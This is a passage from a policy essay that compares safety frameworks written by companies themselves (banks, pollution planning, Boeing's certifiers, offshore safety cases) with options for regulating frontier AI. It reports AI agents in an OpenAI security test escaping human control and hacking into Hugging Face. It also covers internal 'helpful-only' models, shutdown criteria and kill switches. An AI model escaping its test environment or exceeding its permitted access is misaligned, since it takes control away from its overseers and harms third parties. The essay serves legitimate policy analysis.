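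Two things could make the laws look more effective than they were. States that pass such laws may also have stricter inspectors or stronger environmental groups. The plants also reported their own releases, and only for chemicals they used above a certain quantity. A plant whose use of a chemical fell just below that threshold could stop reporting it, so its releases seemed to drop to zero. Stavins and Miller describe a separate analysis of Massachusetts which found that this effect may account for up to 40 per cent of the apparent decline in releases. That figure doesn't apply directly to the fourteen-state comparison, but it shows how much a reporting rule can distort the evidence.

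The laws probably worked because, as Coglianese and Lazer said, many plants could save money by wasting fewer chemicals but hadn't looked for the savings. A plant also had little to gain from hiding problems when it wrote its plan, because the plan didn't commit it to anything.

That advantage is also a limit. Many participants at the conference thought that the largest environmental improvements require heavy investment or a different business strategy, and doubted that planning alone would lead firms to make such changes. Coglianese and Nash concluded that such strategies deserve more use but are not reliable enough to be society's main protection. A planning duty might similarly lead an AI developer to make a cheap improvement to a filter, but it would give the developer little reason to hold back a profitable model.

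The conference also covered a voluntary programme that the US Environmental Protection Agency started with metal finishers in 1998. About 300 firms joined and could show that they had reduced their environmental impact since 1992, but many of the improvements dated from before the programme began. If AI companies sign a code that they already mostly follow, a regulator could similarly mistake their existing practices for effects of the code.

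In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum argue for regulating AI through companies' own risk management. They cite Bennear's result and a fall in foodborne illness after food processors had to adopt HACCP, but add that good results are never guaranteed. The food and chemical cases show that such duties can change what firms do, though both concern harms that happen often enough to be counted.

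### Boeing's own engineers as certifiers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new aircraft design meets its safety standards. It doesn't have enough engineers to check everything, so for decades it has let selected employees of manufacturers do part of the work. From 2009, Boeing ran a unit of such employees, whom it chose and managed. They judged on the FAA's behalf whether parts of a design complied. An FAA office of fewer than 50 people supervised about 1,500 of them.

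The FAA set the standards in this arrangement, and Boeing's employees only checked whether the company met them, whereas under a safety framework the company sets its own standards. The case is therefore better evidence about relying on a company's internal checks than about letting a company set its own level of safety.

Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had added MCAS to make the aircraft handle like older 737s. It also wanted to spare airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of a million dollars per aircraft if the FAA required such training.

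A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reported on the certification in October 2019. MCAS originally worked only in rare high-speed manoeuvres, but Boeing later extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. The panel found that the FAA knew too little about how MCAS worked to assess it independently, partly because Boeing had spread the information across separate documents.

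The House of Representatives' transportation committee found in September 2020 that Boeing had also withheld important information from the FAA. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the outcome catastrophic. The safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. Boeing employees with authority to act for the FAA knew of the test and did not tell the agency. In 2017, Boeing discovered that a warning light meant to show when the two relevant sensors disagreed did not work on most of the aircraft. One of the employees with authority to act for the FAA agreed to postpone the repair until 2020, and the agency learned of the fault only after the first crash.

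They had reasons to stay silent because, like the auditors in Gujarat, they depended on the company they were supposed to check. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

The FAA also failed to use what it knew. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the 737 MAX might have about 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash happened within five months of the first.

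In January 2020, a committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation viewed delegation more favourably. It considered the system effective and did not think a different certification process would necessarily have made the aircraft safer. Commercial flying in the United States had become extremely safe during the decades when the FAA delegated this work. But much of that safety came from long experience with similar designs, and delegation failed on a new feature that Boeing presented as minor.

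The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 kept delegation but restricted it. The FAA must now approve each employee a manufacturer selects to do delegated work. It may not delegate decisions on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including information about systems that can move the controls without the pilot, and may not interfere with these employees' work.

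The Act also required an expert review of such units. In February 2024 the reviewers found that Boeing had reorganised its unit in ways that made retaliation harder, but that managers could still use pay and lay-off rankings to punish unit members, who were therefore still not fully independent of the company.

### Oil companies' own safety arguments

On the evening of 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil platform off Scotland, started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died. The operator, Occidental, had a system of written permits meant to prevent this mistake, but staff did not follow it properly. Government inspectors had visited the platform a few weeks earlier. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, considered such inspections too superficial to test how well the company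 managed safety.

On his recommendation, Britain made operators submit a safety case for every installation from 1993. The operator must identify everything that could cause a major accident, assess the risks, and show that it has reduced them as far as is reasonably practicable. Under British law, this means taking a precaution unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The operator must also show that its management can keep the installation safe. It may not begin operating until the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, has accepted the case.

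The company writes the safety case, but the law sets the standard and a regulator decides whether the safety case meets it. California's SB 53 neither sets such a standard nor has a regulator make that decision. British operators must also obey more specific rules. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) explains that these rules cover well-understood risks with reliable remedies, while the safety case covers the remaining risks, including those that arise when several factors combine on one installation.

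No British installation has had an accident on the scale of Piper Alpha since. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence that safety cases work than it seems. Britain had produced oil or gas offshore for about 20 years before the disaster. If the chance of such an accident was 1 in 20 each year and safety cases changed nothing, there would still be an 18 per cent chance of no such accident in the 33 years since 1993 (0.95³³).

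Gas and oil leaks are much more common, and operators have reported far fewer of them since the 1990s. That is better evidence, since disasters like Piper Alpha begin with a leak. But Britain also got a new offshore regulator, new rules on fire and evacuation, and better equipment in the same period. Production later declined too, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the safety cases.

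Injury rates may also be misleading. The National Academies warn that preventing ordinary workplace injuries may do little to reduce the chance of an explosion or a capsizing. They recommend tracking near misses, though the number of near misses may not match the risk of a major accident closely enough for regulators to set an enforceable limit on it.

A safety case can also fail to match the actual installation. Between 2004 and 2007, the regulator inspected nearly 100 offshore installations and found some in poor condition. Companies varied widely in how well they maintained the equipment their safety cases relied on. Accepting a safety case was useful because inspectors could check the document against the platform.

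The Royal Air Force had a worse experience with the same method. In 2006 one of its Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft shortly before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as a formality. The safety case left many hazards unresolved and missed the one that destroyed the aircraft. OpenAI's proposal to use safety cases for training runs would carry the same risk if the engineers who want to continue a run also write the argument and no outsider can reject it.

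### Five conditions compared

The same five factors explain much of what happened in each of the four cases. But the industries differ in many other ways, and four cases are too few to prove which conditions make this kind of regulation work.

| | Bank models | Pollution plans | Boeing's certifiers | Offshore safety cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's expertise | High, but spread over too many models | Little needed | High, but the FAA knew too little about MCAS | High, built up after 1988 |
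| Measurable outcomes | Yes, defaults | Yes, though plants reported their own releases | Only partly, before an accident | Yes for leaks, no for rare disasters |
| Feedback from small failures | Every year | Every year | Some, but Boeing withheld important test results | Frequent reports of leaks |
| Firm's gain from understating risk | Large | Small | Large | Some, but the company can lose its own installation |
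| Power to refuse | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Estimates too low | Modest, temporary improvement | Two fatal crashes | Probably safer, hard to prove |

Banking met four of the five conditions at least in part, and the banks still underestimated their risk. The pollution laws did some good even though officials had no power to reject a plan. The firms' own incentives seem to explain the difference. A low risk estimate let a bank hold less capital, while a plant gained very little by writing a misleading plan because it was free to ignore the plan anyway.

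A regulator may still need the power to refuse. The states were satisfied with whatever reductions the plants found worthwhile. Britain wanted to prevent another disaster like Piper Alpha even when the precautions cost operators money, so it needed that power. The FAA had it too but used it too late, and for years lacked the information that would have given it a reason to refuse.

### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

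Regulators don't yet have enough expertise. According to the experts who led the drafting of the code, the European Commission's AI safety staff were overstretched in 2025. California's Office of Emergency Services has no right to test models. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report showed that it has the skill to dispute a developer's judgement, but METR is a small private organisation and cannot order a company to do anything. Coglianese and Crum think that regulators of general-purpose AI need resources and talented staff even more than regulators in other fields do.

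Bank supervisors could also compare banks' risk estimates, which AI regulators mostly cannot do with developers' threshold assessments. Two banks that lent to the same company had to estimate the same probability of default, so a supervisor could spot an estimate that was too low by comparing it with the other. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic define their thresholds differently, so one can correctly report that its model is below a threshold while another correctly reports that a similar model is above one.

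Some parts of the problem have *measurable outcomes*. An auditor can measure how many test requests a filter blocks, and a government can count cases of fraud. The dangers that frameworks mainly address are much harder to measure. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI could not yet say whether Astra had reached its "Critical" level, and only on 1 September did it conclude that Astra had. Anthropic could no longer determine how dangerous its models were from quick tests of biological knowledge. Coglianese and Crum argue that even for ordinary harms, the outputs of concern can be too numerous or too hard to define for an outside regulator to monitor.

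*Feedback from small failures* has improved more than the other conditions, at least for cyberattacks and loss of control. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and METR has been looking into incidents at Anthropic. Investigators can learn from these events which safeguards failed without waiting for a catastrophe, much as they can from a gas leak on a platform. But the feedback has to reach the regulator, and California's reporting duty doesn't cover thefts of weights or losses of control unless someone is hurt.

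Developers get hardly any such feedback about biological weapons. A model might give useful advice to someone who then abandons the attempt or fails for another reason. The only trace could be a conversation in the company's logs that looks like a student's. A developer could have several near misses and not recognise them, so a clean record is very little evidence that its safeguards work.

Developers, like the banks, have a lot to gain from understating risk. Declaring that a model has crossed a threshold can be expensive, as Williams and Freund noted about Anthropic's old policy. METR later found that Anthropic's public risk report understated how fast its AI research was accelerating. This doesn't show that Anthropic did so deliberately. Behn and colleagues' result is troubling because the banks' estimates became too low without any sign of fraud.

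OpenAI's conclusion in September, after weeks of uncertainty, that Astra had reached "Critical" is a counterexample, because the finding brought the company burdens and public attention. But those burdens may have been lighter than a law would have imposed. OpenAI decided for itself which safeguards were enough to continue, and a reputation for unmatched cyber skill can also attract customers. If the same finding automatically stopped all training until an agency agreed to let it resume, the company would have a much stronger reason to interpret an uncertain test in its own favour.

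California, New York and the European Union do not require an authority to accept a company's framework before the company releases a model, so the *power to refuse* exists only in weaker forms. The European Commission can require changes or impose a fine after release. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model for a limited time, but only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The US government stopped access to two Anthropic models for 18 days in June 2026, but it used export restrictions, which do not assess whether a developer has made its case.

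Congress or a state legislature could create a power like the British regulator's in a single statute. But an agency that saw only what developers chose to report would be in the same position as the FAA with MCAS. The FAA could withhold approval but did not know about the test results that would have justified doing so.

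## Rules designed outside the company, and how they compare

Congress is considering AI safety rules that a public authority would write. The leading ideas include federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation and compulsory incident reports, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). In early December 2026, lawmakers still disagreed about which of these to enact and whether to override state laws. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but President Trump favours industry "self-policing" and could veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

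An authority that writes the rules still has to know what happens inside the companies, as the FAA's experience with MCAS showed. How much it has to know depends on the form of the rule.

### Prior approval

Under prior approval, a developer would have to persuade an authority to approve a model before training, using or releasing it. Congress has not created such a system for AI. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, states that its section on frontier models does not authorise one.

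This form is the most demanding for officials, because they must judge every model on its merits. If they wrongly refuse a model, the developer loses sales and the public loses its benefits, such as finding security flaws before criminals do. If they wrongly approve one, third parties may get hurt. Officials also have a personal reason to refuse, because a disaster caused by a model they approved could end their careers, while few people will miss a model they have never seen.

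Once an approval agency exists, it can adapt quickly by asking the next applicant for different evidence. Defining what needs approval is harder. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban the release of superintelligence and to pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists some of the criteria in the bill's definition: the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without permission, and to keep running when a person tries to shut the model down. OpenAI's Astra can already find and attack flaws in well-defended systems, so the ban might cover it if meeting one criterion were enough.

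Senate negotiators discussed a weaker power that would have let the government block a model it considered unsafe, and let the company challenge the decision in federal court, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the plan would also have overridden some state AI laws. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

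The difference between approving and blocking matters most when nobody knows how dangerous a model is. A developer that needs approval has to produce the evidence, so the model stays off the market while its danger is uncertain. If the government has to block a release instead, it must produce the evidence itself, and the developer can release the model if that evidence is lacking, as would probably happen under the court procedure in Anthropic's draft bill.

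### Prescriptive rules for security and testing

Whoever writes a prescriptive rule has to know which measure will work. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a law that bans developers from using race as a variable. Under such a law, a model could still learn to discriminate from postcodes, and the ban might keep the developer from finding and correcting the problem.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require developers of advanced systems to maintain a way to shut those systems down (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). An inspector could test this in an afternoon by asking a company to switch off a model. But a switch helps only if somebody notices that the model is misbehaving, and it can't stop a stolen copy running elsewhere.

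Companies waste money on a prescribed measure that turns out to be useless. If a measure goes out of date, the public bears the harm, and the company has an excuse because it did what the rule required. Congress may take years to correct a statute, but a technical agency can move faster. The proposed Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST, the federal standards institute, write guidelines on tracking AI agents and monitoring what they do, although guidelines alone are seldom binding.

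Prescriptive rules suit precautions that change slowly. Encrypting a model's weights and keeping a list of who can access them will probably remain sensible for years, while a method of testing for dangerous abilities may be outdated within months.

### A maximum accepted risk

A legislature could instead limit the risk itself and let each developer work out how to stay below the limit. For example, a law could allow each developer at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a disaster that kills a thousand people. Legislators could choose that figure without understanding how models work, because how much danger the public should accept is a political question that engineers have no special authority to answer. They also wouldn't have to revise the figure whenever the technology changed.

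Nobody could check compliance from developers' track records. If five developers went ten years without a disaster, officials would have 50 developer-years of evidence. By the same rule of thumb used for filter tests (an upper limit of about 3/*n*), this would show only that the yearly risk was below roughly 6 per cent, which is 600 times the legal limit. Officials would have to rely on calculated estimates, based mostly on information from the developers. German banks underestimated their risks even though supervisors could compare the estimates with actual defaults every year. If a developer's estimate is too low, the public bears the extra risk and may not find out until a disaster happens.

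*The Great American AI Act* (2026), a June draft from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, set no fixed number for acceptable risk. Like the later FRONTIER Act, it defined acceptable risk relative to a model's anticipated benefits. The permitted risk therefore grows with the predicted benefits, and the developer will often make that prediction.

Performance standards work better when testers can measure the result. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, suggest that standards bodies could require a certain level of resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its restrictions. Coglianese and Crum would accept a standard performance test for AI-assisted brakes because brakes have a single function. They expect such tests to be much harder to apply to models with many uses.

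### Government testing before release

The US government already tests some frontier models by agreement with their developers. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The agreements did not give the institute the power to stop a release. It has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The House draft of June 2026 would have established CAISI in law but had it write "voluntary standards", as ArcaMax reported.

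The June executive order created a second voluntary route. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models it covers, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they share the model with other trusted partners. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The public may wait longer than 30 days, because general release usually follows the partners' trial, as Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out.

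Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Secure A.I. Development Act in July to make testing compulsory. Developers would have to give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before release or face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). OpenAI was earning about $27 million a day in June 2025, so the minimum fine would have been less than half a per cent of its daily revenue. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would put the Energy Department in charge of reviewing the most advanced systems and set fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

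Warner also introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act with Senators Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. The bill would create an AI Safety Board with 45 days of access to a model before release. Opponents in the Senate blocked it in September 2026.

If a developer releases a model every three months, a 45-day test takes up half that time. A shorter test burdens the developer less but makes officials more likely to miss something. Even 45 days may be too short for biology, where Anthropic's laboratory studies couldn't keep pace with new models.

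Government testers have some advantages over a developer's own staff. They may know classified details of weapons or of attacks on government networks, and they can change their tests without waiting for a new law. It is also hard to train a model to pass a secret test, but outsiders can't check whether officials apply such a test fairly. In August, Sen. Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators complained about "unpredictable oversight" and opaque standards (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). A more basic weakness of voluntary testing is that a developer can stop taking part or release the model despite an alarming result.

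### Liability

Liability requires officials to know the least in advance. Crowell & Moring describe two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking. Liability could work fairly well if the victim can identify the attacker and prove a loss.

Liability works badly for catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion runs a 1 per cent chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the developer can lose at most its own value, so its expected loss is only $10 billion. A safeguard that removed the danger would be worth up to $100 billion to society, yet the developer would have no financial reason to spend more than $10 billion on it.

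Representative Ro Khanna is planning a bill with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards. The threat of prison does not depend on how much money the company has, but prosecutors would have to prove which employees did what.

Courts can apply an old legal standard to a new technology without waiting for legislators, but they may take years to rule, and until then a developer can't be sure what they will consider reasonable. In September, Senate negotiators discussed a "duty of care" that the Commerce Secretary could enforce by demanding proof of reasonable precautions and sending in government auditors. Reuters could not determine what would count as reasonable, which was also a difficulty with SB 1047.

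### The case for leaving the methods to developers

Coglianese and Crum's case for management-based regulation starts from the fact that officials lack some of the knowledge all these rules require. AI models differ in their design, training data and uses, and all of these keep changing. A fixed rule specifies how a company must handle a danger the regulator has already recognised, while a duty to manage risk requires the company to keep looking for new ones.

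Coglianese and Crum illustrate this with a fatal 2018 accident in Arizona. A self-driving car detected a woman crossing a dark road 5.6 seconds before it hit her, but it couldn't work out what she was. The human supervisor was allegedly watching television on her phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that a regulator or outside auditor who had reviewed the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night.

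They also allow for rules set outside the company. For example, a regulation could require a chatbot to give crisis line details to anyone who asks how to harm themselves. If an AI tool could do greater harm, or has caused trouble before, the regulator could require more frequent monitoring or even require the company to get its plan approved.

Schuett and colleagues propose moving from principles to rules over time. The law would first require developers to meet broad principles, such as reducing risk to an acceptable level, and regulators would closely monitor how they did so. As good practice emerged and regulators gained expertise, the law would become more specific. A few requirements could be specific from the start, such as those on what information developers must report about their models. Developers might have to submit a safety case before releasing a model, and some officials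 might work permanently in developers' offices.

This proposal rests on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues say that stricter rules might be preferable if some are wrong. They assume that the risks change quickly and are poorly understood, that safety practices are immature, that developers are best placed to improve those practices, and that developers can cope with legal uncertainty. These four still look reasonable. The other three are that developers' incentives conflict with the public interest, that regulators have limited expertise and information, and that regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules.

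The last assumption matters most. Judging is usually easier than writing, but it still takes experts with access to the evidence, and European and Californian officials have been short of either experts or access. A broad principle that nobody can enforce constrains a company no more than Birch's framework does.

US nuclear regulation developed in the opposite direction, as Schuett and colleagues acknowledge, starting with concrete rules and becoming more principle-based later. But the nuclear regulator had its own experts to write those first rules, while AI companies have most of the expertise on frontier AI.

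### Whether a company can set its own limit

In a September 2026 letter from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), more than a dozen organisations asked Senate leaders to have the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. They wrote that the companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety", and complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

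There is a strong objection to letting a company decide how much danger is acceptable. A developer earns money from a release, while much of the risk falls on people who earn nothing from it, so even an honest developer will tend to accept more risk than those people would. The objection to letting the company choose its methods is much weaker, because its engineers may well know best which safeguard is likely to fail, whatever the company's attitude to risk.

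Management-based regulation answers the objection only if the regulator can reject a plan for leaving too much risk. A company can follow a careful process at every step and still choose a limit that suits its business. Schuett and colleagues come closer to answering the objection because they want regulators to assess whether a developer's systems are safe enough and to correct practices that fall short. They are unsure whether conflicting incentives are a reason to prefer principles or rules, since companies may interpret a principle to suit themselves but may also do only the minimum that a rule requires.

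Governments can choose a bad limit too. Trump has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and an administration that believes this might accept more risk than some developers would. Legislators could guard against this by putting the limit in a statute, requiring officials to give reasons, and letting courts review their decisions. Voters can at least replace a government, but they have no say in who sits on a developer's board.

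### The Hugging Face incident under five kinds of rule

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was using in a security test escaped human control and hacked into Hugging Face. The incident was serious, but it fell short of what the state laws count as a catastrophe. In early November, Baker Botts noted that no incident the leading AI companies had disclosed had caused widespread deaths or more than a billion dollars of damage.

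| Kind of rule | What it would have required before the attack | What it would have required afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Framework law (California's SB 53) | A published account of how OpenAI manages catastrophic risk from internal use, and compliance with it | A report only if the attack met a narrow definition; possibly a penalty if OpenAI had broken its framework |
| European code | An assessment of the risks of cyberattack and loss of control, and safeguards that made them acceptable | Probably a report within five days, as a serious cybersecurity breach; the AI Office could not yet impose fines |
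| Audit | A check on whether the test environment was as isolated as OpenAI intended, if the audit covered it | An investigation of which control failed, and a check on the repair |
| Prior approval | Nothing, if only a release needed approval; proof of isolation, if dangerous tests did too | Possibly a halt until the authority accepted the repair |
| Liability | No particular precaution, only the prospect of paying damages | Compensation, if Hugging Face sued and proved its loss |

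OpenAI might have had nothing to report under SB 53, which counts a loss of control only if somebody is hurt. It would have had to report if the agents had deceived it in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe, but settling whether they had could take lawyers much longer than the 15 days the law allows for a report.

The FRONTIER Act would remove this doubt by making a loss of control reportable even when nobody is hurt. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of October 2026 would also cover failures of critical safeguards and dangerous cyber capabilities, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. A broad definition will bring in many trivial reports, which the authority will need staff to sort, but it will also bring in near misses that other developers could learn from.

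Warner is sceptical of relying on incident reports. "We can't wait to have an incident and then look back", he said of the bipartisan Senate bill in Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'*. He's right that a report comes too late to protect the people harmed in the incident it describes, though it may protect others later.

To prevent the attack, a rule would have had to apply to the test itself. An audit of the test environment might have found the weakness. Independent engineers might also have found it, if a short prescriptive rule had barred any hacking test until they had tried and failed to get out of the environment. That rule is easy to write with hindsight, but before July officials would have had to guess that the danger lay in the test and not in the release of a finished model.

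### Models that companies use only themselves

Many frontier AI rules take effect when a company releases a model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how the European rules, SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill treat models that a company uses only internally. Such a model may be more dangerous than the version customers get. Companies often use internal "helpful-only" models that follow any request, and an internal model may be able to change the company's code or start training runs.

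Kwon and Casper found three gaps:

1. *Scope.* It is often unclear whether a law covers internal use at all. SB 53 and the RAISE Act refer to using a model "extensively" inside the company but don't define the word. The EU AI Act exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, which leaves room for argument about a model that helps to design its successor. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has no means of enforcement against a company that never releases its model.
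2. *Timing.* The laws rely on assessments at particular moments, but companies can change an internal model continuously.
3. *Information.* Customers, researchers and journalists notice problems with released models. Regulators have no such signs of what companies use internally, and a power to demand documents is of little help if they don't know what to ask for.

Suppose Alder assesses an internal coding model in January, lets it edit the company's main code in February, and lets it start training runs in March. The model is the same but can now do much more damage. SB 53 doesn't specify whether either new permission requires a new assessment.

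Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where federal inspectors work on site and see monitoring data as it comes in. For AI, a law could require developers to register their most capable internal models and notify the authority before giving any of them new powers. New York will register developers, but not the models they use internally. The FRONTIER Act goes further in one respect, since it would let the Commerce Secretary restrict internal use in an emergency, but the Secretary could act only after learning of the emergency.

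### What company frameworks tend to leave out

A developer's framework deals with the risk from its own models. If ten developers each run an independent 1 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the public faces a yearly chance of about 9.6 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰), even though each developer could truthfully report that it had kept within its own limit. Some dangers also arise only when someone combines the output of several companies' models. For example, a criminal could get harmless-looking parts of a plan from each, and no single company would have the logs to notice. A public authority could compare reports from all the companies and limit the total risk.

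Company frameworks also tend to concentrate on sudden disasters. Coglianese and Crum cite a database of more than 1,000 AI risks and describe other kinds of harm. Their examples include a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned because it favoured men, and social media recommendations that a London coroner considered a factor in a 14-year-old girl's suicide. Harms like these can affect huge numbers of people without counting as catastrophic under SB 53.

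Expecting one safety framework to deal with all of them would be unreasonable. A law on hiring can apply to employers whichever model they use, and existing discrimination law already does. Cantwell proposes human oversight of AI decisions about employment, health care and credit, and a way for people to challenge them. This would protect a job applicant even if the model's developer had never thought about hiring.

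Smaller developers are another omission. Anthropic's June proposals would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts. A small company could cheaply adapt a powerful model someone else trained, remove its safeguards, and stay outside the rules.

Sen. Mark Warner's July bill would instead define a frontier model by what it can do. It would cover a model that performs well at seriously dangerous tasks, or that somebody "could" modify to do so (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). This would catch the small company, but a developer might have to run expensive tests to find out whether the law applied to it. Legislators could combine the two approaches by putting full duties on the largest developers and letting the authority add any model that tests show to be dangerous.

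### Which tasks to give to whom

A statute can give each regulatory task to whoever is better placed to do it. The table assumes a public authority with skilled staff and access to the companies, but an authority may lack either.

| Task | Better placed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Decide how much risk is acceptable | Public authority | The company profits from a release, while others bear much of the risk |
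| Find out how a particular model could fail | Company | Its engineers know the training, the internal tools and the logs |
| Set minimum security for model weights | Public authority | Many good measures are already known, and the government knows more about foreign spies |
| Choose safeguards above the minimum | Company | The best method depends on the model and changes quickly |
| Test for dangerous abilities | Company during development; public authority for a second test | The company can test every day, but the authority has classified knowledge and less reason to want a pass |
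| Judge whether the evidence of safety is good enough | Public authority, with outside evaluators | The company would be judging its own case |
| Detect an incident | Company | The first signs are usually in its own systems |
| Define which incidents to report | Public authority | The company has a reason to choose a narrow definition |
| Stop a dangerous model | Company at first; public authority if the company doesn't act | The company can do it in minutes but loses money by doing so |
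| Watch for risks across several companies | Public authority | No developer can see its competitors' logs |
| Decide on compensation | Courts | They can hear both sides and order the company to pay |
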